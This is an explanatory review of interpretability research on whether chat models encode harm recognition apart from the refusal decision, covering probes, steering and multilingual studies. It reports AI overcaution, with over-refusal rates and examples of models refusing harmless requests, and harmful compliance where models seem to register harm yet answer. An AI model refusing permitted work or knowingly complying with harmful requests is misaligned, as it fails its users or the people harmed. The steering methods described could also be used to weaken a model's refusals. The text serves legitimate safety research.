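# Whether language models encode harmfulness recognition separately from the decision to refuse

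## Harm recognition, refusal and how they are measured

Chat models are language models trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions, and nearly all of them refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, which teaches it only to predict how text continues. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Refusals are visible in the replies, but it is less clear what happens inside the model beforehand. The model may recognise that a request is harmful and refuse for that reason, or it may have learned which requests to refuse without making anything that could properly be called a judgement about harm.

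Here, harm recognition means the model's internal representation of how harmful a request is, regardless of how the model responds. The refusal decision is the internal computation that determines whether the model refuses or complies. The two usually match, so the informative cases are those in which they seem not to.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. A model that declines to answer "how do I kill the lights in my room?" appears to have reacted to the word "kill". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a similar question as an illustration in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and their records of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, contain real examples. When asked for the easiest way to sever employment with a company, the model replied that it could not provide such information and suggested a career counsellor.

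*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic test of this failure, contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt, refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part, while GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. These rates apply to the 2023 models. Llama 2 refused outright 24 of the 25 questions that put an alarming word in a safe setting, even though its replies mostly acknowledged the setting. For example, it would not discuss killing someone "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. The replies don't show whether the word raised the model's internal estimate of harm or triggered a refusal while that estimate stayed low.

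The opposite failure occurs when a model rates a request as harmful when asked, then carries it out. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), a small single-author study, tested four large models for something close to this. Each model first rated a request's harm from 1 to 5 and predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request alone in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance 3 times. It was wrong more often on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful" (20.7%) than on borderline ones (9.0%). Gondil proposes that models recognise these requests as harmful but have a higher threshold for refusing than they predict. GPT-5.2's errors fit this explanation less well, with 45 in one direction and 55 in the other. The harm rating was the best predictor of error, but the correlation was modest (0.27), and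 a rating that a model writes in one conversation is only indirect evidence of what it computes in another.

A model that answers a harmful request may recognize the harm and answer anyway, perhaps to please the user. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, call this explanation a hypothesis until someone measures harm recognition independently. Their results give reason for caution. In the largest of their three Qwen3.5 models, a training method that cut sycophancy (excessive flattery and validation of the user) by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning raised direct refusal of harmful requests by only 2.1%.

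One could try to score recognition and refusal separately using only a model's replies. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that read images as well as text, does this with two independent calls to an AI judge. In one, the judge assesses whether the reply withheld the help. In the other, it assesses whether the reply named, alluded to or warned about the risk, even if the model then helped. A reply that withholds help and acknowledges the risk counts as a genuine refusal, while one that withholds help with no sign of understanding why counts as a blind refusal. A single safe-or-unsafe score would merge the two. However, the recognition score depends on what the model writes. In XSTest, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were the same stock apology. A model with that habit would score as blind on every harmful request it declined, even if it had recognized the harm internally.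 Researchers therefore examine the model's internal computation.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector one after another. This running vector is the residual stream, and the values it takes on a given input are activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

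$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term, a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers added, and researchers can examine it too.

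In chat models, attention runs only backwards, so a token's vector can reflect that token and the ones before it. Software wraps the user's text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply starts. The instruction-final token is the last token of the user's own text and the first whose vector can reflect the entire request. The prompt-final token, usually a template marker, is the last token before the reply. Its vector can reflect both the request and the closing markers, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from this position. Most earlier studies measured at the prompt-final token, and Zhao and colleagues added the instruction-final one.

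### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they contain. To build one for harm, a researcher runs many requests labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activation at one layer and one position, and fits a rule, typically a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a cut-off. If the rule sorts new requests correctly, the activation contains information that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and that a weighted sum can extract.

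Whether the model makes any use of that information is a separate matter, which, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), early work largely took for granted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the gap vivid with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three internal values:

$$a = i+j, \qquad b = i+j+k, \qquad c = k .$$

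The output is $b$. A probe on $a$ recovers $i+j$ perfectly, and a probe on $c$ recovers $k$ perfectly, yet overwriting $a$ and $c$ with any values would leave the output unchanged. Similarly, a harm probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the representation it reads when deciding whether to refuse.

Researchers therefore intervene on the model's activations. An early method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's performance depended on the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. It used interchange patching, which copies some of the activations from one input's run into another's to see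 which activations affect the output. In the final layer, probes on the object tokens read the count accurately, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

Much of the work on refusal uses a direction in place of a trained probe. The recipe is to average the activations of one group of inputs, average those of another, and subtract:

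$$v = \mu_A - \mu_B .$$

The vector $v$ is the harmfulness direction when the groups are harmful and harmless requests and the activations come from the instruction-final token. It is the refusal direction when the groups are refused and accepted requests and the activations come from the prompt-final token. How far a new activation lies along $v$ serves as a score. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Each of these directions is called a feature and tends to activate for one interpretable concept.

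Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observing how the output changes. Wang and colleagues did this with a sycophancy feature in the smallest of their models. Adding the feature's vector made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting the same amount made 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent. Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the direction affects the model's later computation.

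A large enough intervention can change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. When Wang and colleagues added vectors during training, random features at high strength matched or beat the chosen one in their largest model. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures that represent it. A refusal also doesn't show whether the added vector acted directly on the decision to refuse or raised the model's estimate of harm, which then led it to refuse.

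### Four kinds of case

Crossing the harmfulness of the request with the behaviour of the model gives four cases.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Intended refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

A signal for harm should be high when the request is harmful and low when it is harmless, whether or not the model refuses. A signal for refusal should be high whenever the model refuses and low whenever it complies. The two signals should therefore match when the model refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one, and differ when it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

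Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation consists of a common part, plus a vector $H$ when the request is harmful, plus a vector $R$ when the model is going to refuse. A comparison of intended refusals with ordinary help then gives

$$\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, accepted}} = H + R ,$$

a mixture, with no way to tell how much of it belongs to each. Comparing harmful compliance with ordinary help isolates $H$, and comparing over-refusals with ordinary help isolates $R$. Real activations need not add up so neatly, but the problem does not hang on the arithmetic. If the model refuses every harmful example in a dataset and accepts every harmless one, the label "harmful" and the label "refused" are the same list of ones and zeros. A probe that fits one fits the other, and more data of the same sort will not help.

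Harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses can separate harm recognition from refusal, but both are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues found that their models refused almost everything in two standard collections of harmful requests, so they looked for accepted ones in a third collection with 44 categories of risk, some of which models often let through. They took the refused harmless requests from XSTest. The resulting groups inevitably differ in more than harm and refusal. XSTest's safe questions contain alarming words by design, and the harmful requests that models accept may well be milder or less obviously harmful. XSTest partly addresses this problem because Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe questions by making minimal edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", which keeps the wording nearly constant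 while the harm changes.

### The single refusal direction

The best-known result on refusal is based on the mixed comparison. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal of harmful instructions depended on a single direction in each model. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

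Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by subtracting mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful instructions and typically answer harmless ones, so the subtraction yields something like $H + R$. This made it natural to treat the direction as the model's representation of harm. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, describe it as a "linear predictor of input harmfulness" and draw it as a scale from safe to harmful. Zhao and colleagues list several other studies that make the same assumption. Steered outputs also seem to support it. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. But this is weak evidence, because a model that has begun to refuse will go on to produce a reason, and danger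 is the usual one. Arditi and colleagues called "refusal direction" a functional description and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no such simple interpretation.

In their first experiments, on Llama 2 7B Chat in 2023, the experimenters wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all asking in the same sentence pattern how to make some object. They then patched activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. Patching six attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, made the model start to refuse requests about things like pies, and doubling the heads' contribution made the refusals explicit. The model still wrote about pies while refusing. The experimenters conjectured that early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature and that later layers combine it with the task to produce the refusal. This was a reasonable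 guess, but the evidence was thin because it covered only one model, one sentence pattern and one sort of harm. And since the model refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, the patched activations could equally have been an early stage of the refusal decision.

Separating these readings requires the other two cells of the table, which Zhao and colleagues use to report a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. If this result holds up, one can ask whether recognition and refusal can each change without affecting the other. Even if they can, it would remain unclear whether a model's recognition of harm depends on its world knowledge or could rely on wording alone. World knowledge here means what the model has learned about things, people, causes and consequences, whether or not it is used for safety. A person draws on such knowledge to see that a question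 about a medicine is dangerous, because they know what the dose would do to a body.

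## A harmfulness signal located apart from the refusal signal

Zhao and colleagues looked for a harmfulness signal separate from the refusal signal in the chat models Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. They had noticed that refusals in these models depended heavily on the closing tokens of the chat template, so they suspected that a model encodes harmfulness at the end of the user's text and forms a refusal only when it processes those closing tokens.

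### Clustering by harm and by refusal

Zhao and colleagues take their refused harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections of plainly worded harmful requests. They take their accepted harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and from the XSTest questions that the model answered. They count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they miss refusals worded in other ways.

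At each layer, and separately at each of the two token positions, they average the activations of the refused harmful requests and those of the accepted harmless requests. These two averages are the cluster centres. A new request with activation $h$ then gets the score

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}) .$$

The cosine of two vectors, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. So $s$ is positive when the activation is more similar to those of the refused harmful requests, and negative when it is more similar to those of the accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues put the boundary at zero but say the best boundary may lie elsewhere, since the clusters probably overlap.

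In the simplified arithmetic used earlier, the two centres differ by $H + R$, so Zhao and colleagues leave accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones out of the centres and use them as test cases. If accepted harmful requests score above zero at some position, $H$ outweighs $R$ there, and if they score below zero, $R$ outweighs $H$.

At the last token of the instruction, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, whether or not the model refused them. This held in all three models and across layers. At the last token of the whole prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse or accept them. This second grouping appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results are averages over each group, so individual requests may not follow the pattern.

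Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring at the neighbouring tokens, from just before the end of the user's text to the end of the template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The instruction-final token was the only one where both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

The form of the requests might explain part of this. XSTest's safe questions end in a question mark, while AdvBench consists mostly of commands, and the vector at the instruction-final token is taken from that last word or mark. The XSTest questions that a model answered help form the harmless centre, so the ones it refused could lie near that centre partly because they have the same form. At the prompt-final token, every request ends with the same marker, so punctuation should matter less. The refused questions could move towards the other centre there partly for that reason and partly because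 the model refuses them. This explanation is harder to apply to the accepted harmful requests, because most of them come from a different collection from the one used for the harmful centre and they still landed near that centre.

### Belief scores

To get one number per request, Zhao and colleagues average the score over all $L$ layers, once at each position:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s^{\ell}_{\text{instruction-final}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s^{\ell}_{\text{prompt-final}} .$$

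They call these scores the model's beliefs of harmfulness and refusal. Each belief is an average difference in similarity, not a probability, and a request that scores 0.2 is not twice as harmful as one that scores 0.1. The average weights every layer equally, so layers with no signal can dilute a strong signal in a few others.

Suppose a three-layer model refuses the question "How do I kill the lights in my room?" All the numbers in this table are invented.

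| Layer | Instruction-final: harmful centre | Instruction-final: harmless centre | $s$ | Prompt-final: refused centre | Prompt-final: accepted centre | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | −0.14 | 0.79 | 0.58 | +0.21 |
| Average | | | −0.09 | | | +0.12 |

Activations at the same layer and position have a lot in common whatever the request, so all the cosines are fairly high and only the differences between them matter. Here $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ is −0.09 and $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$ is +0.12. The question's activation is closer to those of harmless requests at the end of the user's text, but closer to those of refused requests by the end of the template. On this account, the word "kill" set off a refusal without raising the model's estimate of harm.

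The real scores that Zhao and colleagues plot for Llama 2 have the same pattern. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, which fits the suggestion by Röttger and colleagues that particular words can trigger a refusal. Many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive harmfulness scores, so the model appears to have registered the harm and answered anyway. Others did not, and in those cases the model may have failed to register it. The evidence for separation is therefore clearer in over-refusal than in harmful compliance. On ordinary requests, the harmfulness and refusal scores were fairly strongly correlated, as expected if models mostly refuse what they register as harmful.

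### What a cosine of 0.1 means

Zhao and colleagues report that on Llama 2 the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction averages around 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Squaring the cosine shows that about 1% of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

Whether 0.1 is small depends on what chance would produce. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries per token. Suppose that one direction is fixed as the first axis and the other is a random vector of length 1. The cosine is then just the random vector's first entry. The squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

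$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016 .$$

The two directions are close to perpendicular, but they overlap more than a random pair would. Their cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, the average for random pairs.

Real activations, however, vary much more along some directions than others, and two differences of means from the same model will tend to share those directions whatever they represent. If the variation were confined to 100 equally important dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions would have a standard deviation of 1/10, and a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. A suitable baseline would be, for example, the cosines between directions for unrelated contrasts in the same model, at the same layers and positions. It would also help to compare harmfulness directions computed from separate halves of the data, because noise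 in the averages pulls cosines towards zero.

Zhao and colleagues instead compare 0.1 with the average cosine between the refusal direction and instructions' activations, which is 0.57 for new refused instructions and −0.14 for accepted ones. Each cosine in these averages is between one instruction's activation and a direction, whereas 0.1 compares two directions, so the averages are little help in judging how small 0.1 is.

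An average over layers can also hide differences between them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine at each layer, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at both positions so that the two directions differed only in position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were tightly coupled around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular late in the network. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' steering results for the closely related Llama 3 8B. In that model, both directions produced the most refusals at layers 9 and 11, close to the depth where *HARC* found the strongest coupling.

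Qwen2.5 7B had no such peak in the middle layers, and the cosine of its two directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers. Across five model families, Chua and colleagues found the cleanest separation in Llama and Gemma, with more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. They compared each family at a layer chosen partly because the two directions were far apart there, so the comparison is biased towards finding separation. How far apart the directions are appears to depend on the model and the layer.

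*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar cosine, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which leaves almost no overlap if the scores follow bell curves.

Even a cosine of exactly zero would not establish that refusal is independent of harm recognition. A cosine compares the directions in which two signals lie, and one signal can still cause the other. Suppose that an attention head reads how far the activation at the instruction-final token lies along the harmfulness direction, and adds that amount of the refusal direction at the prompt-final token:

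$$h'_{\text{prompt-final}} = h_{\text{prompt-final}} + (\hat v_{\text{harm}} \cdot h_{\text{instruction-final}})\, \hat v_{\text{refusal}} .$$

Here $\hat v$ is a direction scaled to length 1. Even if the two directions are perpendicular, the refusal signal can follow the harm signal exactly. This happens routinely in networks, since an attention head can read along one direction and write along another. A low cosine means that the two signals can vary separately without interfering with each other, but whether they do depends on the model's later computation. Zhao and colleagues investigate this by steering along each direction while asking the model whether a request could cause harm.

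### Harm directions for different risks

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions vary in the same way across kinds of harm, as they should if the refusal direction were only a copy of the harmfulness direction at a later token. They computed both directions separately for each category of CatQA, a set of harmful requests sorted into categories such as physical harm and illegal activities. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

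A simple model shows what these figures could mean. Suppose that each category's direction is a shared part $S$ plus a part $T$ specific to the category, with all the parts at right angles and each kind of equal length in every category. The cosine between two categories is then

$$\frac{\lVert S \rVert^2}{\lVert S \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2} .$$

Under these assumptions, a value of 0.6 means that 60% of the harmfulness direction's squared length is common to all the categories and 40% is specific to one category. For the refusal direction, a value of 0.89 means that 89% is common and 11% is specific.

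The differences also affected what the models did. Zhao and colleagues took requests about hate, harassment and violence, asked Qwen2 whether each could cause harm, and subtracted a harmfulness direction from its activations. The direction for that same category reversed the model's judgement on all the requests, while the direction for political campaigning reversed it on 32% and an average over all the categories on 52%. The direction for adult content also reached 100%, so some categories that people would separate appear to be close together in the model. Each rate is the best over all layers, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

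Zhao and colleagues conclude that models may have a fine-grained understanding of different risks, but the category-specific part could also be ordinary subject matter. Activations at the end of the user's text contain plenty of information about the request's topic, and requests about election campaigns differ from everyday instructions in topic as well as in harm. Comparing each category with harmless requests on the same topic would remove most of the difference in topic. The steering result shows that the category-specific part affects the model's judgement, but it doesn't show whether that part represents a type of harm or a subject that the model associates with harm. In Llama 2, the oldest of the three models, the categories were more alike than in Qwen2 or Llama 3.

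The move from specific to general also appears with single words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how a Qwen3.5 model's activations change when one of 99 harm-related words is inserted into a prompt. At the word's own token, 70 to 88% of the change was specific to that word, and the change barely predicted refusal (a rank correlation of about 0.2). Just before the reply, the dominant component was shared across words and associated with refusal. This is consistent with a model first representing the particular word, then reducing it to a common signal that bears on whether to answer.

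### The same separation across languages

The clustering study used English requests and dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that handles English and the major Indian languages and writes out its reasoning before it replies. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan used harmful requests and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

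They computed a harmfulness direction for each language from the model's input. At layer 11 (of layers 0 to 18), the directions for the five Indian languages had cosines of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with the English one. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way across these languages. The English direction was longer (37.4, against 22 to 25 for the Indian languages), which means that harmful and harmless requests lay further apart in English.

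For refusal, Kompella and Mahajan compared generations in which the model refused with generations in which it complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This point comes after the last token of the prompt, so their refusal-related change is not quite the same as the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues. Its cosine with the harmfulness direction was at most 0.10 at every layer. When measured separately by language at layer 11, the cosine ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. The length of the refusal-related change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at the last layer, although part of this growth probably reflects the unusually large activations in the last layer.

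Kompella and Mahajan also measured the gap between refused and complied generations along the harmfulness direction. It peaked at layer 9 with a Cohen's *d* of 0.95, meaning the two averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen refused case would score higher than a randomly chosen complied case about 75% of the time. This would be a large effect in many fields, but it is a weak basis for predicting a single reply, and they call the signal weak. The value isn't directly comparable to the 5.01 for GPT-OSS, which measures the distance between harmful and harmless requests. A model can separate those requests almost perfectly even when the strength of its harm signal poorly predicts which ones it will refuse.

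In Sarvam-30B, too, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular but causally linked. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that the model had complied with and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of them (95% interval 50 to 78%), compared with about 13% when they added a random direction of the same size, and it refused only 4% of harmless requests. The effect weakened sharply when they added the direction beyond layers 11 and 12. Adding it in a single pass raised the probability of refusal words for a couple of layers, but this effect disappeared by the output. The harm signal in this model therefore appears to contribute to refusal gradually, as the model writes.

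Kompella and Mahajan propose that refusal is uneven across languages because of what happens after harm recognition. In each layer of Sarvam-30B, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm. At layer 11 the English and Indian-language lists overlapped substantially, with a Jaccard index (the shared experts as a fraction of all those on either list) of 0.43. By the last layer the index had fallen to 0.03, about what chance would give. The overlap showed the same pattern in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. But that model wrote no reasoning in their tests, so the finding that refusal builds up during the reply comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

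Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, covered more languages and found a less clear-cut result. They paired 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless versions of similar structure and length, which are a closer control than everyday instructions. They translated the pairs into 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much training text exists. They then ran the translated pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

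In the top three tiers, probes trained separately for each language distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85 from early layers onwards. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they came close to guessing in late layers. Machine translation may account for some of that decline, since a poor translation can lose the harmful meaning before the request reaches the model.

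Ifebi and colleagues emphasise the third tier of languages, which includes Hindi and Swahili. The models refused far fewer harmful requests in these languages than in the top two tiers, but the probes still detected harm. Ifebi's team takes this to mean that the models recognise the harm but don't turn it into a strong enough refusal signal. However, the team trained the probes at the last token of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. In English, where refusal and harmfulness mostly coincide, a probe at that token could reach a high AUC by detecting refusal instead of harm. The third tier gives better evidence because the two coincide less often there, although the remaining refusals could still help the probe.

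Ifebi and colleagues also found much less agreement between languages than Kompella and Mahajan did. They built a small harmfulness subspace for each language from the probes' weights and measured the smallest angle between it and the English one. Even for other languages with plenty of training text, the angle was between 40 and 65 degrees. For languages in the lowest tier, it was 85 to 90 degrees, roughly the angle expected between unrelated subspaces of this size in about 4,000 dimensions. The cosines in Sarvam-30B correspond to angles of only about 18 and 26 degrees.

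The methods may explain much of this gap. Kompella and Mahajan compared differences of means, which are fairly stable. A probe with thousands of weights trained on only 770 requests can separate the groups in many ways, so two probes may point in quite different directions even when the underlying difference is similar. Sarvam-30B's developers also built it specifically for Indian languages, which could have made its representations more alike.

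Ifebi and colleagues then compared the strength of the harm signal at the instruction-final token with that of the refusal signal at the end of the template, language by language. The correlation was −0.79 in Aya, −0.68 in Llama and +0.53 in Qwen. They take these results as evidence that harm and refusal are decoupled, but correlations this strong suggest that the two are related, although the sign differs between models. The negative correlations also fit poorly with their explanation that refusals fail because too little of the harm signal reaches the refusal direction. If that were true, languages with a stronger harm signal should tend to have a stronger refusal signal, but in Aya and Llama they tended to have a weaker one.

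## Steering tests of whether the two signals do different things

Two nearly perpendicular directions can still carry signals that rise and fall together, so Zhao and colleagues steered their three models along each direction to see what changed. They first counted how often steering made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally accept. They added the full difference of means, $v$, to the hidden state $h$ of every instruction token, giving $h' = h + v$, at one layer at a time.

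In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate on the harmless requests peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction, at layer 9, and at 100% with the refusal direction, at layer 11. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, even at the layer where it caused the most.

### Why causing refusal proves little

Zhao and colleagues built the harmfulness direction mainly from refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, so it mixes $H$ with $R$. This makes the 94% weaker evidence that harm recognition leads to refusal than it would be if the direction contained only harm. The clustering results suggest that $R$ is small at the instruction-final token, but even a small refusal component could matter when steering adds it to every token of the instruction. The refusals could come from $R$ alone, with no change in the model's estimate of harm, or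 equally from later layers responding to the harm signal, and counting refusals doesn't show which explanation is right.

High refusal rates also hide differences between directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal-related directions at a range of steering strengths. Those linked to safety and content policy raised refusal steeply and levelled off early, while those linked to a model's lack of ability or to unclear requests raised it more gradually. At high strength, they all behaved almost identically. Rates of 94% and 100% are both close to the maximum, so the small gap between them is weak evidence that the two directions are similar.

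The weaker effect in Qwen2 and Llama 2 is slightly more informative, because if the two vectors captured the same signal, they should have worked about equally well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models consider harm when deciding whether to refuse, but that the harm signal is sometimes not enough. The harmfulness vector may also have been shorter than the refusal vector, relative to the activations it was added to. To separate harm from refusal, the researchers needed a task in which the two would lead to different answers.

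### The reply inversion task

To separate the two signals, the test prompt states a user's request, then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical first word of a compliant reply, and "No" resembles the start of a refusal. In ordinary use, a stronger belief in harm and a stronger tendency to refuse both make a refusal more likely. Here, a belief in harm makes "Certainly" more likely, while a tendency to refuse makes "No" more likely.

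The table sets out what each reading of a direction predicts, along with the results for Qwen2.

| Prompt | Steering | Answer if the direction represents harm | Answer if it promotes refusal words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Moved to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly stayed "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Tended towards "Certainly" |
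| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Moved to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Stayed "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call harmless requests harmful, and subtracting it made the model call harmful requests harmless, as we would expect if it represents harm. The same direction causes refusals in the ordinary format, so it can't just be promoting agreeable words like "Certainly".

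For the refusal direction, two of the three results are weak evidence. When the model already answers "No" and continues to answer "No", the vector may have pushed towards "No" or done nothing. The same is true of harmful prompts that stay at "Certainly". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, similarly warns that patching experiments can produce misleading effects when an outcome is already at its ceiling. The third row is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, subtracting it from a harmless request should have left the answer at "No", but the answer tended to move to "Certainly". In this task, then, the refusal direction affected which word the model chose, and its effect was the opposite of what a harm signal would produce.

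Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3 and with two other questions, one about wrongdoing and one about ethical standards. They had to adapt the question to each model because the models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request. This is a reasonable fix for small models, but it means the experiment used wordings already known to work for the task.

### Was it the direction or where they added it?

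Zhao and colleagues also added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, to change the model's view of the request without affecting how it read the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect when added only there, so they added it to every token, including the template's closing tokens, just before the model chooses its first word.

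The main comparison changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to. A vector added to the closing tokens can affect the words "No" and "Certainly" more directly than one added only to the request. If the harmfulness direction were added to the closing tokens too, it might also make a particular word more likely.

When each direction was added only to the request, the harmfulness direction changed the answers and the refusal direction barely did. This fits the view that the refusal direction doesn't carry the model's estimate of harm. But the refusal direction was taken from a template marker, so the result may also be explained by such a vector having no function in the middle of a sentence.

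Another of their tests avoids part of this problem. They computed the difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions at several neighbouring token positions, then added each resulting direction to the tokens before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the instruction's last token was the most effective at making the model call harmless requests harmful. They steered the same tokens each time, so the place of steering can't explain why the directions differed in effect. The lengths of the vectors still might, since activations at template markers can be much larger or smaller than those at ordinary words.

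### What the word "No" means

A reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, because a model that says a request could not cause harm has answered the question. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the reply inversion task, which casts doubt on whether it represents refusal.

The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. They suspect that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with certain words, and that the direction mostly carries a signal to produce those words. They predicted that without the forced choice between "Certainly" and "No", the steered model would give mixed replies, sometimes ignoring the question and declining to answer, and sometimes still saying something like "No". They had not tested this prediction, but it would be worth testing. The direction would look more like a decision not to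 help if the model declined to say whether the request was harmful, and more like a preference for negative words if the model gave a considered answer of "No".

The objection is weaker against the harmfulness direction, but the choice of answer words is a problem there too. "Certainly" means harmful in all four versions of the question that Zhao and colleagues list. Another version could ask whether the request is safe, so that "Certainly" means safe. If the direction represents harmfulness, adding it should then change the answers for harmless requests from "Certainly" to "No". Labels unrelated to agreement, such as A and B, would also work.

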